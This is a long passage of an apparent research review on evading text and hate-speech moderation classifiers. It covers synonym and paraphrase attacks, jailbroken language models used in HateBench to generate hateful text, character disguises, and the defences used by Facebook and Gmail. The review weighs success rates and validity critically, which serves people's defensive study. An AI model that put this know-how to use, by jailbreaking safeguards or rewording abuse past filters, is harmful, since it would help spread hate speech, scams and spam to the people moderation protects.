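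| Whole film reviews | 215 | 1,134 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |

Most of the apparent vulnerability disappeared. In one example that remained, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" turned a negative prediction positive. Any reader would still understand the phrase as negative, so the mistake is the classifier's.

Strict limits throw out good synonyms along with bad ones, so some of the texts they excluded may have been valid. When Morris and colleagues removed only the limit on word pairs, attack success on film sentences rose back to 52.9%. The result therefore depends heavily on one cutoff applied to one table of word vectors. The share of texts with a valid synonym attack is probably between the two success columns, and likely nearer the lower one for attacks that preserve meaning.

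### Why the similarity checks fail

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked at where unsuitable substitutes come from. One popular attack, PWWS, takes its candidates from WordNet, a lexical database that lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but it doesn't check which sense the sentence uses. For example, PWWS may replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it", though the two are synonyms only in sentences like "I recommend that you leave". Of 26,600 substitutions PWWS made in news stories, 20% were synonyms in the right sense and 75% were synonyms in a wrong one.

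TextFooler's table of word vectors did no better at supplying synonyms. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and about one in a wrong sense. Around 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. WordNet is a strict test, since it omits many words that would fit the context. A wrong word also doesn't always change the label readers give a text. In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave texts altered by PWWS their original label 75% of the time.

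The sentence-level check was meant to catch bad substitutions that the word table allowed. But when Chiang and Lee replaced words with their antonyms, the Universal Sentence Encoder similarity scores were about the same as with synonyms, because sentences that share nearly all their words get nearly the same vector.

When an attack appears to succeed, it is hard to tell whether the error came from the classifier or from the encoder that checks whether the altered text keeps its meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", it correctly accepts "Two men are sitting down". An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly reports a contradiction. The encoder gives the two versions a similarity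 score of 0.93, so the experiment counts the encoder's mistake as a classifier error. Morris also attacked the similarity models directly and succeeded less than half as often as against the classifiers, which suggests that many of the recorded errors are real classifier errors.

### Insults are harder to replace than opinions

One odd word rarely hides the opinion in a film review, because the reviewer usually expresses it several times. But an insult often depends on a single word, and the attack's importance ranking picks out that word. A true synonym of an insult is usually another insult, which a well-trained classifier also detects. A milder word will get through more easily, but it may remove the violation. The swap is an evasion only if readers find the new word insulting and the classifier doesn't flag it.

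*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) introduced ToxicTrap, an attack related to TextFooler that succeeds only when a classifier's label for a toxic text changes from toxic to harmless. Replacing the last word of "The village idiot" with a cruder insult lowered a classifier's toxicity score from 93% to under 0.1%. Using synonyms alone, one version of the attack got 97% of correctly flagged Wikipedia comments past one classifier and 67% of tweets past another, with only about 40 queries per text.

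Some of those successes removed the abuse from the tweet rather than hiding it from the classifier. When the researchers used BERT to suggest the replacements, an insult in one tweet became "child" and a slur in another became "wolf", and the classifier correctly passed both tweets.

Two of the same Amazon researchers, with new colleagues, later tried to clean up this kind of data. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 versions of earlier attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and some that misspell words, on toxic Wikipedia comments and tweets. They put the output through four automatic filters and had people judge 200 texts from each stage.

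| Stage | Texts left | Removed at this stage | Still toxic, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | – | 88.5% |
| After removing exact duplicates | 475,248 | 461,494 | 88.8% |
| After a grammar check | 425,048 | 50,200 | 88.7% |
| After removing unnatural text | 401,782 | 23,266 | 88.0% |
| After removing text that models found harmless | 264,672 | 137,110 | 94.2% |

Only 28% of the texts survived, but not all of the other 72% were invalid. About half of the raw output was duplicates, because many of the attacks are variants of one another and produce the same sentence.

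The last filter was not a good measure of validity either. It kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic, and one of them was right just 76% of the time. Based on human judgements before and after filtering, only an estimated quarter or so of the 137,110 texts it removed were harmless. That estimate is rough because it relies on samples of 200, but the filter clearly discarded many texts that were still insulting.

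Human judgements are more informative than the raw success rate, because people judged about one in nine of the raw "successes" harmless. In a valid example, "imbecile" became "knucklehead", which is still an insult. In an invalid one, "incompetent idiots running Seattle" became "capable geeks running Seattle", which is closer to a compliment.

The one-in-nine figure is probably too low for synonym swaps, because the pool also includes misspelling attacks, which rarely change what a word means. The annotators also used a very broad definition of toxicity, which included non-explicit requests for sex advice. A threat that became a mild insult could still count as toxic, even though it would no longer break the same rule under most platforms' policies. Label preservation requires the same violation, but Zhu and colleagues checked only for toxicity in general.

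They then tested the filtered texts on moderation tools that had not been used to produce them. Meta's Llama Guard missed 77% of the altered toxic Wikipedia comments, but it had also missed 44% of the unaltered ones. Detoxify's miss rate rose from 9% to 36%. OpenAI's moderation service missed 24% of the unaltered comments and 22% of the altered ones, so the attack had no visible effect there, but on tweets its miss rate rose from 25% to 36%.

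Zhu and colleagues call these miss rates attack success rates, but they don't subtract the comments the tools would have missed without any changes. The altered and unaltered comments also don't match exactly, because the altered ones all started from comments that another classifier had caught. All these tools are versions from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the models that platforms use now.

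### People swapping words by hand

If synonym substitution is a realistic threat, people should be able to do it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave 43 crowdworkers film reviews and asked them to fool a classifier by replacing single words while preserving the meaning. Unlike ordinary platform users, the workers saw the classifier's score after every change, and the interface highlighted the words that most influenced that score.

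The workers flipped the decision in 49% of the reviews. Other readers then judged that only 58% of the successful versions still had the original sentiment, so perhaps three reviews in ten ended as valid attacks. On the same reviews, TextFooler flipped 99%, and 93% of its successes kept the sentiment. The workers needed about 11 queries for each valid attack, compared with TextFooler's 515, but they took nearly two hours on average to do four reviews.

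In a warm-up task, the same workers tried to write reviews that the classifier would mislabel, with no limits on wording, and 80% of their attempts succeeded. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter has the same freedom and can rewrite the whole sentence or misspell a word. Replacing words one at a time with exact synonyms is a convenient rule for an algorithm, but Mozes and colleagues suggest it may be an unrealistic constraint even for people.

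### The case for using the attacks anyway

Researchers who build these attacks can reply that a test can be useful without imitating users. If changing "film" to "films" reverses a decision, the classifier relies on something it shouldn't, whether or not anybody would exploit it. Developers can also train on the altered texts. When Bespalov and colleagues did this with their tweet classifier, ToxicTrap's success rate fell from 72% to 11%, with no loss of recall on ordinary tweets.

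Invalid examples seem to do surprisingly little harm in training. Zhu and colleagues retrained a small classifier that had missed 75% of their altered comments. It missed 15% after training on texts filtered for validity and 17% after training on the same number of unfiltered texts. The unfiltered texts worked slightly better for Detoxify.

The extra training increased false positives. Zhu and colleagues had also altered harmless comments to make them look toxic to a classifier, and Detoxify wrongly flagged 1.6% of these before the extra training and 23% after it. Training only on disguised insults makes a classifier more likely to flag odd wording in general. Adding altered harmless comments to the training data, in numbers that balanced the toxic ones, brought the false positive rate down to 4%.

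All these gains are against other algorithmic attacks. Neither team tested its retrained classifiers on text that real users had disguised. The benefit is uncertain even against algorithmic attacks. Jin and colleagues reported that training on TextFooler's output raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%, but Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five training runs for each set of data and found no significant change.

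Chiang and Lee reject the diagnostic argument for most existing attacks because they don't consider nonsensical texts reasonable inputs for testing a model. They are right about examples like "capable geeks", where there is nothing to diagnose because the classifier made no mistake. The diagnostic argument does hold for examples that people have checked, so substitutions must preserve the label whether a test is meant to diagnose a model or to simulate users.

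High accuracy under attack can also be misleading. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) took a classifier of sentences about films and rescaled its scores so that nearly all of them were close to 100%. Its decisions stayed the same, but its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18% to 54%, because deleting a word no longer measurably lowered the score and the search had little to guide it. When Raina and colleagues undid the rescaling, most of the apparent robustness vanished. A platform that shows users only whether a message went through hides the scores completely, which leaves almost no information for ranking words by importance.

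## Paraphrases written by language models

A paraphrase attack doesn't need to rank words, so it doesn't need the scores that TextFooler relies on. The attacker asks a language model to rewrite the message, posts the result, and asks for another version if the filter blocks it. The attacker only needs to know whether the message went through, which chat filters like Roblox's reveal.

Rewriting the whole message also avoids the traces that other attacks leave, such as misspellings that a spell-checker could correct and odd characters that could be normalised. It can remove every blocklisted word and make the harm implicit. For example, "They gave the whistle to a man who can't count to eleven" contains no insulting word, so a classifier can recognise the insult only if it infers what the sentence implies about the referee.

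Labels are harder to preserve with paraphrases than with synonym swaps, which leave most of a sentence unchanged. A paraphrase can change any part of the sentence, including the part that broke the rule.

Paraphrase attacks are older than chatbots, though few researchers pursued them. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trace them to 2018, when Iyyer and colleagues trained a network to rewrite sentences to fit a grammatical template. Gan and Ng wrote adversarial paraphrases by hand in 2019, and Qi and colleagues used a model that changes a text's style in 2021. Roth and colleagues suspect that the approach stayed rare because paraphrase models were hard to train and their output drifted from the original meaning. Their own attack fine-tuned a paraphrase model against classifiers of film reviews and financial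 news. One successful paraphrase replaced "decreased to" with "were limited to" in a sentence about net sales of EUR 49.8 million, which changed the classifier's label from negative to neutral. They also had to forbid the model from adding words like "however", which softened a sentence without really rewriting it.

### HateBench and its simulated campaigns

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares paraphrasing with older attacks on hate speech detectors. To get hateful text, the researchers had six language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller open ones) write about 34 identity groups, both normally and after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts with a median length of about 50 words. Two of the researchers labelled each text, and a third joined in when they disagreed. They judged 3,641 texts hateful, all but 340 of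 them from jailbroken models.

Shen and colleagues then ran eight detectors on the texts, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate, an encoder trained on 13 collections of tweets. Without any attack, the detectors did fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.864 for TweetHate, 0.852 for OpenAI's service and 0.821 for Perspective. All eight did worse on posts that people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, where Perspective's F1 was 0.679.

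Perspective's F1 also fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.621 on GPT-4's. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models are harder to police, but much of the drop came from false positives, which are a real problem but a different one from missed hate speech. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective, which mistook friendly swearing for hate, classified only 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts correctly.

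Shen and colleagues tested evasion directly by simulating campaigns in which a black-box attacker can see the detector's scores and wants to flood a site with hate speech automatically. They took 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all flagged, and ran five attacks on them, from misspellings to paraphrases. BLOOMZ-3B, a small open model, wrote the paraphrases and never refused.

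The table compares the paraphrases with TextFooler, which had the highest success rates. Three of the authors checked a sample of 30 texts for each attack and detector. They counted a text as equally hateful if it was still hateful and aimed at the same group. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the share of texts that passed this check.

| Detector | Attack | Success rate | Queries per text | Still equally hateful | Estimated valid evasions |
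|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | TextFooler | 96.6% | 329 | 73.3% | 71% |
| Perspective | Paraphrase | 82.4% | 19 | 34.8% | 29% |
| OpenAI moderation | TextFooler | 97.4% | 222 | 92.6% | 90% |
| OpenAI moderation | Paraphrase | 93.9% | 11 | 44.4% | 42% |
| TweetHate | TextFooler | 97.5% | 207 | 85.7% | 84% |
| TweetHate | Paraphrase | 83.3% | 17 | 39.1% | 33% |

More than half of the paraphrases checked were no longer hateful or had a different target. The estimates in the last column are rough because each is based on at most 30 texts, but the gap between the two attacks is far too large to be due to sampling error.

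TextFooler's texts stayed hateful more often than its results elsewhere would suggest, likely because changing five or six words in a 50-word tirade usually leaves it hateful. Most of its failures came from replacing the words that named the targeted group. When Shen and colleagues kept it from changing those words, it still evaded the detectors 85% to 96% of the time, and at least 95% of the texts stayed as hateful as the originals.

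One big practical advantage of paraphrasing is that it needs fewer than 20 queries per text. Even so, an attacker could have ten or more posts blocked for every one that gets through, and many sites would suspend the account before then.

Shen and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of queries to the detector by copying it. They collected its verdicts on their own texts, trained an encoder to imitate them, and ran TextFooler against the copy. They then needed to submit each resulting text to the real detector only once. With the better of two copies, 47% of the texts got past Perspective, 33% past OpenAI's service and 50% past TweetHate. Training the copy required roughly 5,800 verdicts, about as many queries as TextFooler would make when attacking 18 texts directly. Copying therefore makes sense for a long campaign against a service that anyone can query freely. It is much harder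 against a platform's private filter, because each query requires submitting a post.

### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole exercise in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, using nine detectors and nine language models. The additions included OpenAI's newer moderation model, omni-moderation, and three more recent text generators.

OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss produced no hateful texts this time, even with the old jailbreaks. Mistral-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, produced 1,253 from 1,836 attempts. So OpenAI's safeguards have improved, at least against two well-known jailbreaks, but an attacker can use a different model. Models can also refuse to paraphrase text. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sensitive sentences without telling it to soften them, and it sometimes refused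 the most offensive ones.

Becker and colleagues had too many texts to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini as a judge. On the original HateBench texts, it agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, marking 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful ones as harmless. The researchers also labelled a sample of the new texts themselves, and found that about one in five of those the judge had marked as hateful were not. These errors matter more for comparing detectors than for the attack experiments, where three detectors also had to flag every text. Omni-moderation came first on the new dataset, with an F1 of 0.891, but Becker and colleagues point out that it may have benefited from having the same maker as the judge.

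The paraphrase results barely changed. The table shows attack success rates for the original experiment, a rerun on the same 120 texts, and tests on 120 fresh texts from the original dataset and 120 from the new one.

| Detector | Original result | Same texts | Fresh texts | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 82.4% | 84.9% | 79.8% | 84.2% |
| OpenAI moderation (old model, then new) | 93.9% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
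| TweetHate | 83.3% | 88.3% | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Becker and colleagues also found a flaw in how Shen and colleagues had picked their 120 texts. They had counted a text as "flagged" by OpenAI's service at a much lower threshold than the one they used to decide whether an altered text had evaded it. Six of the unaltered texts were already below the second threshold, and others were presumably close to it. On the fresh sample, success rates for all attacks on Perspective and TweetHate were about six percentage points lower on average. The threshold error didn't involve either of those detectors, so it explains the drop only if the borderline texts were mild enough to make attacks on them easier too. With 120 texts in each sample, some of the difference could also be chance.

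OpenAI's new model held up slightly better than the old one against most attacks. The largest gain was against the version of TextFooler that doesn't change group names. That attack's success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%, while the success rate of paraphrases fell by only two points. An update that makes a detector less sensitive to single words may do little against a paraphrase that changes every word.

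The replication's weakest evidence is on whether the paraphrases were still hateful. The researchers checked ten that got past each detector and found that three were equally hateful for Perspective, seven for omni-moderation and eight for TweetHate. The total is 18 out of 30, or 60%, compared with 35% to 44% in the original study. With so few texts, the true figure could be between about 42% and 75%. Becker and colleagues conclude that all the detectors remain weak against adversarial campaigns, and the single-word attacks support that well. The paraphrase results support a more modest claim, that the detectors miss many paraphrases and perhaps half of those missed are still hate speech.

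### Implied insults in Chinese

Both HateBench papers started with openly hateful text and ran it through a paraphraser, which made the hatred less explicit. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out to make the hostility implicit, and measured the effect of this separately from that of disguised characters. One of their examples, "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain", insults somebody without using an insulting word.

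Kang and colleagues' system, CITA, works in Chinese and has three stages. A language model first learns to write hostile replies to discussion topics. Further training makes its replies more indirect. Smaller models then disguise some characters, for instance by replacing them with emoji or with characters that sound alike. They tested the output of each stage on seven detectors: two commercial moderation services, three general-purpose models that have since been superseded, and two open models from Chinese developers.

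Like Zhu and colleagues, they use "attack success rate" to mean the share of toxic texts that a detector misses, so the figures need a baseline. The first column of figures in the table shows this baseline, averaged over five public datasets of Chinese posts.

| Detector | Ordinary toxic posts | Hostile replies | Made more implicit | Characters also disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 80.54% | 84.14% | 90.33% | 91.78% |
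| Baidu | 82.70% | 83.72% | 90.05% | 91.16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.58% | 70.90% | 79.15% | 78.65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.82% | 55.86% | 67.49% | 68.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.80% | 55.17% | 64.93% | 67.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.62% | 32.55% | 44.80% | 46.66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.42% | 34.21% | 41.80% | 41.61% |
| Average | 54.35% | 59.51% | 68.36% | 69.48% |

The commercial services missed more than 90% of CITA's final texts, but they had also missed more than 80% of ordinary ones. They may be poor detectors, but they probably use a narrower definition of what to block than the people who labelled the datasets. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B were the strongest detectors, but still missed 41.61% and 46.66% of the final texts, respectively. Kang and colleagues give no false positive rates for this comparison, so these two models may have done better partly because they flag more text overall.

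Making the replies implicit raised the average miss rate by almost nine points, and disguising characters added just over one. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the disguise made no real difference, probably because an implied insult has no offensive word to hide. CITA's last stage wasn't built to test disguised characters on open insults, so they may still work well there.

The nine-point rise isn't purely an effect of rewriting either, because it compares two different sets of toxic replies. The model wrote new replies to the same 1,361 topics instead of rewording its earlier ones, and only texts judged toxic counted, which left 725 direct replies and 1,055 implicit ones. GPT-5.4 also missed more of the final texts that came from sarcastic posts (85%) than of those that came from direct attacks (53%).

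Both HateBench teams checked only small samples of the texts their attacks produced. Kang and colleagues had people verify the output of each stage, and three annotators with a background in Chinese linguistics rated samples from 1 to 5. Average harmfulness was still 3.97 after the last stage. Naturalness fell from 4.20 to 3.59 once the characters were disguised, so the annotators noticed the disguise.

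The problem with the ratings is that the annotators saw the topic along with the reply, while the detectors saw only the reply. One topic is whether women graduates face discrimination when they look for work, and the reply is that the employer picked only the prettiest female student. Without the topic, that reply could just as well be a complaint about the employer. One disguised version replaces the character for "female" with a similar-sounding surname, and the researchers' own English translation refers to "a student surnamed Lü" instead of a female student.

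Another reply says that a man who nitpicks in the comments is showing everyone what ineffective speech looks like. The reply is unfriendly, but few platforms would delete it, and a detector that passes it is arguably right. A linguist may call a reply toxic even though it breaks no site's rules, and this happens more often as insults become more indirect. The 69.48% is therefore best read as a miss rate for veiled hostility, and it is unknown how much of that hostility would break any platform's rules.

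An attack trained only to evade a detector can lose the hostility it was meant to preserve. In one control experiment, Kang and colleagues trained the model to get past a detector with no reward for staying hostile, and people judged just 9.6% of its output toxic. When the model was trained for both goals, the figure was 77.5%. Synonym attacks failed in the same way, on a smaller scale, when they changed "idiots" to "geeks".

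Kang and colleagues also trained a detector on CITA's texts. It averaged 91.97% accuracy on the five public test sets, compared with 90.83% for a detector trained on a mixture of the public datasets. But on the test set that focuses on disguised toxic language, it was less accurate than the other detector, at 94.53% compared with 98.53%, so training on veiled insults does not replace training on altered characters.

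### Are people doing this?

The best evidence that anyone uses language models to get text past a filter comes from email. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) covers malicious and unwanted messages that the security company Barracuda collected between February 2022 and April 2025. By the end of that period, language models were writing 51% of the spam and 14% of the emails that impersonate colleagues or business partners to steal money, according to Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers*. These figures are estimates, because nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a language model wrote an email.

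Some of the spam looks machine-paraphrased. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) shows two emails that seem to be reworded versions of one message. The company thinks attackers are testing which wordings get past defences and attract more clicks. In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao says attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and avoid errors.

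That motive is an inference from the emails, and clean grammar would help a fraudster even without filters. Barracuda had also detected these messages, so we can't tell from them how often rewording works. Spammers also have a reason to paraphrase that most rule-breakers lack. Filters can spot many copies of the same message, so varying the text helps even when no version contains anything forbidden.

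The AkiraBot campaign came closer to platform moderation. It advertised a dubious search-ranking service in website chats and contact forms, using OpenAI's models to write a different message for each site. SentinelOne's *AkiraBot* estimates that it targeted more than 400,000 websites and got through to at least 80,000 from September 2024 onwards. OpenAI has since disabled the account key behind it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered AkiraBot Evades CAPTCHA to Spam 80,000 Websites* quotes the investigators as saying that the changing text "likely helps" the messages pass spam filters. But AkiraBot also had tools for defeating CAPTCHAs and hiding its network traffic, and nobody has measured how much the wording contributed.

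There is even less evidence that people use language models to rewrite hate speech to get past filters. Shen and colleagues cite GPT-4chan, a model whose bots wrote 15,000 posts in one day on a 4chan board, about a tenth of everything posted there. They also found custom versions of ChatGPT that people had built to write hateful posts. These cases show that people will automate abuse, but not that anyone rewrites it to get past a filter, and there was little need to on a board notorious for hate speech.

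None of these sources documents a user paraphrasing a rule-breaking post with a language model to evade a social platform's moderation. The practice may be rare, since somebody who wants to insult a referee can think up a sly remark in seconds, and a player whose chat message was just blocked can reword it faster by hand. The attack makes more sense for scams and organised campaigns, which need many versions of the same message.

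Paraphrasing by language models may be more common than the record suggests, because a good paraphrase is hard to find afterwards. Unlike an altered spelling such as "id.iot", a fluent paraphrase gives researchers no distinctive string to search for. A platform would have the best chance of finding one if it kept each blocked message together with whatever the user sent next.

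## Obfuscated text at Facebook and Gmail

Facebook and Google classify text from billions of people, so their staff see ways of disguising text that outside researchers have to guess at. Facebook staff have described a defence against posts that beg for likes, and Google staff have described one against spam in Gmail. Both defences deal with misspellings, odd symbols and look-alike letters, which are much easier to recognise afterwards than a fluent paraphrase.

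### Posts that beg for likes

Engagement bait is a post that asks its viewers to like, comment on or share it. Facebook demotes such posts, so people who want a large audience have a reason to disguise the request. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) lists ten kinds of alteration, drawn from earlier research and from disguised public posts on Facebook, and matches each with a repair. Three of the four researchers worked at Facebook.

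| Alteration | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol between all the letters | l.i.k.e | Remove the repeated character |
| A space between all the letters | l i k e | Remove the repeated character |
| An invisible character between all the letters | like (looks normal) | Remove the repeated character |
| Look-alike or accented letters | lîke | Character table |
| Several symbols that together look like a letter | `SH/\RE` | Character table |
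| Punctuation in random places | lik,e | Spelling vectors |
| Spaces in random places | lik e | Spelling vectors |
| A neighbouring key | lime | Spelling vectors |
| Swapped letters | sahre | Spelling vectors |
| Vowels repeated or dropped | likee | Spelling vectors |

Two of the repairs are fixed rules. The first joins consecutive single letters. It also deletes a symbol that appears as every second character in a word. The symbol has to appear at least twice, so this step ignores words of one or two letters. The second rule replaces characters using a public list of look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding text. Bhalerao and colleagues added 38 combinations to the list, such as `/\` for "A".

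The other five alterations follow no pattern that a simple rule could undo. For these, the researchers describe each word by how closely its spelling matches the words on a reference list. For two different words a and b, the score is

similarity(a, b) = length of the shorter word ÷ L(a, b)

where L is the edit distance, the smallest number of letters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. If the words are identical, L is zero, so the score is set at twice the word's length instead.

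If the reference list contains only "like", "share" and "please", the spelling vector of "likee" has three scores. Deleting one letter turns "likee" into "like", which has four letters, so the first score is 4 ÷ 1 = 4. Turning "likee" into either "share" or "please" takes four changes, and the shorter length is five in both cases, so the other two scores are 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The vector is therefore (4, 1.25, 1.25). The vector of "like" is (8, 1, 1), which points in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

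But "bike" gets (4, 1, 0.8), which is even closer to "like", at 0.99. A longer list separates more words, and the one in the experiment had about 385 entries, but Bhalerao and colleagues acknowledge that "probable" and "provable" would probably still get the same vector. Because spelling alone doesn't distinguish a disguised word from a different word, they trained a small neural network on 40,000 public posts to predict the spelling vectors of a word's neighbours, so that each word's final vector also reflects the words it tends to appear with.

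### A fair test of the repairs?

The test posts were written by real Facebook users, and annotators had labelled them as bait or not. The researchers then altered every word longer than two letters, choosing one of the ten alterations at random each time. Somebody begging for likes would disguise "like" and "share" but not "the". Aggarwal and Zesch warn that adding noise to every word probably overestimates the damage to hate speech detectors, and the same should hold here. The repairs were tested only on the ten alterations they were designed for, so the results overstate how well they work. The paper doesn't report how many Facebook posts contain any of the ten.

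The table shows AUC, which measures how reliably a classifier scores bait higher than other posts. Guessing gives 0.5, and the last column shows how much of its lead over 0.5 each classifier lost when the text was altered. FastText is an older method that builds a word's vector from the short letter sequences in it.

| Classifier | Original posts | Altered posts | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
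| Spelling vectors, with both rules | 0.704 | 0.673 | 15% |
| FastText, with both rules | 0.763 | 0.723 | 15% |
| FastText alone | 0.761 | 0.632 | 49% |
| BERT, with both rules | 0.714 | 0.649 | 30% |
| BERT alone | 0.713 | 0.612 | 47% |

The paper's abstract contrasts the spelling vectors, which fell from 0.70 to 0.67, with FastText, which fell from 0.76 to 0.64 (0.63 in the detailed results). This comparison is unfair because this FastText classifier ran without the two rules. With them, it lost the same share of its lead as the spelling vectors and still scored better on altered posts than the spelling vectors did on clean ones. Its vectors were also learned from only 5,000 posts, compared with 40,000 for the spelling vectors.

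The spelling vectors' score fell by only 0.03, but it started low, so a site that chose them for that small drop would catch less bait, disguised or not.

The two rules produced most of the improvement and did not reduce accuracy on these English posts. Training FastText on altered posts helped much less. With 5,000 original and 5,000 altered posts, it scored 0.649 on altered text, only slightly above the 0.635 it scored with 10,000 original posts. Adding the rules raised both scores to about 0.75.

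### Gmail's new way of reading words

Google changed how the classifier reads words instead of repairing the text first. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tokeniser replacement that has no vocabulary, so no spelling is unknown to it.

RETVec starts from the number that Unicode assigns to each character, such as 105 for "i". It writes each number as 24 binary digits and joins the digits for up to 16 characters, which makes 384 digits per word. If a sender replaces one letter of "idiot" with a Cyrillic lookalike, the digits for the other four letters stay the same, whereas a tokeniser can split the altered word into different pieces from the original.

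A small neural network then compresses the 384 digits into 256 values. Bursztein and colleagues trained it on words from 157 languages. They used 20 copies of each word, and in 16 of those copies they inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped up to a quarter of the letters. Training moved the vectors for copies of the same word closer together and the vectors for different words further apart. RETVec has the same aim as Facebook's spelling vectors, but it learns from examples which spellings belong together.

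The researchers first tested it on a news-topic classifier, using three published character-level attacks. The attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time on average, compared with 71.3% when the same classifier used SentencePiece, a common tokeniser. Nearly all of that gain came from the binary digits, since the attacks succeeded only 45.6% of the time without the small network. Missing letters remained the hardest typo, probably because a deletion moves every later letter into a different position.

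The RETVec paper then tested the vectorizer in a version of a model from Google's spam filter, using the company's internal evaluation data. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, recall rose by about 0.51%, and the new model caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed. It also responded 30% faster.

Google's public announcement of the change, *Improving text classification* (2023), reports a 38% improvement in the "spam detection rate", 19.4% fewer false positives and an 83% reduction in the use of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The 38% may be the share of previously missed spam that the new model catches, since it can't mean that Gmail caught 38% more spam if the paper's numbers describe the same filter. On that reading, the gain of 0.51 percentage points in recall implies that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%, which is still a large difference at Gmail's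 scale.

Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* also reports that missed spam fell by nearly 18%. This figure may be lower than 38% because Google used part of the improvement to block fewer legitimate emails. The model could catch 38% of the missed spam at a fixed false positive rate, but it would catch less while also making 19.4% fewer false positives. Google hasn't published a breakdown that would confirm or rule out this explanation.

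Gmail's results come from real spam, unlike Facebook's, which come from altered posts. But they don't separate disguised emails from ordinary ones, so some of the gain may come from RETVec's better handling of accidental typos or of languages other than English. Google says people also use look-alike and invisible characters against its classifiers in YouTube comments, but the results are only for Gmail.

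Google has since added a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, and attributes the drop to several new security features, including this model. RETVec's contribution to the drop is unknown.

Meanwhile, spammers have continued to hide text from readers. An email can contain sentences in a tiny or transparent font, which the recipient never sees but a classifier may read. This refines the trick that Gröndahl and colleagues tried, which was to add harmless words to hateful posts. An encoder that copes with misspellings doesn't help, because the hidden words are spelled correctly. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such attacks in one retail-themed campaign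 since April. In an example from Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, hidden text led GPT-4o mini to mistake a phishing email that asked for action for a message about scheduling a meeting. The fix is to remove invisible text before classification.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Characters can also be hidden without email formatting, because the text a computer stores may differ from the text it displays. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov et al., 2021) sorts these attacks into four classes. An attacker can insert invisible characters or replace letters with look-alikes (homoglyphs). Control characters meant for Arabic and Hebrew can make a line appear in a different order from the stored one. A backspace can remove an extra letter from the screen while leaving it in the stored text.

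This was a black-box attack, but it relied on the classifier's scores. A search algorithm kept 32 altered versions of each sentence and improved them over up to ten rounds, making at most five changes. Boucher and colleagues ran it on 250 toxic Wikipedia comments against an open toxicity classifier from IBM. Look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect, most likely because the tokeniser discarded them. The researchers also tested 50 sentences on Perspective and found it vulnerable.

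Some of these attacks would be difficult to use in a real post. In one of the paper's examples, "You are a coward and a fool" drops from 96.8% toxic to 8.2%, but the altered version relies on backspaces to delete extra letters. According to the researchers' website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, deletions display properly only in some settings, such as the output of a Python program. On many sites, readers would presumably see the extra letters. Look-alike and invisible characters are more practical. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested both in text messages and found that they arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

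Spammers knew about invisible characters long before researchers did. SANS Internet Storm Center's *An unusual "shy z-wasp" phishing* traces invisible hyphens in phishing messages back to at least 2010, and dates zero-width characters that got past Office 365's filters to 2018. Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) describes several campaigns that broke up keywords with invisible characters. By October 2025 the technique was common in the body of phishing emails and had spread to subject lines, according to Ullrich (2025).

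### Hateful tweets in borrowed letters

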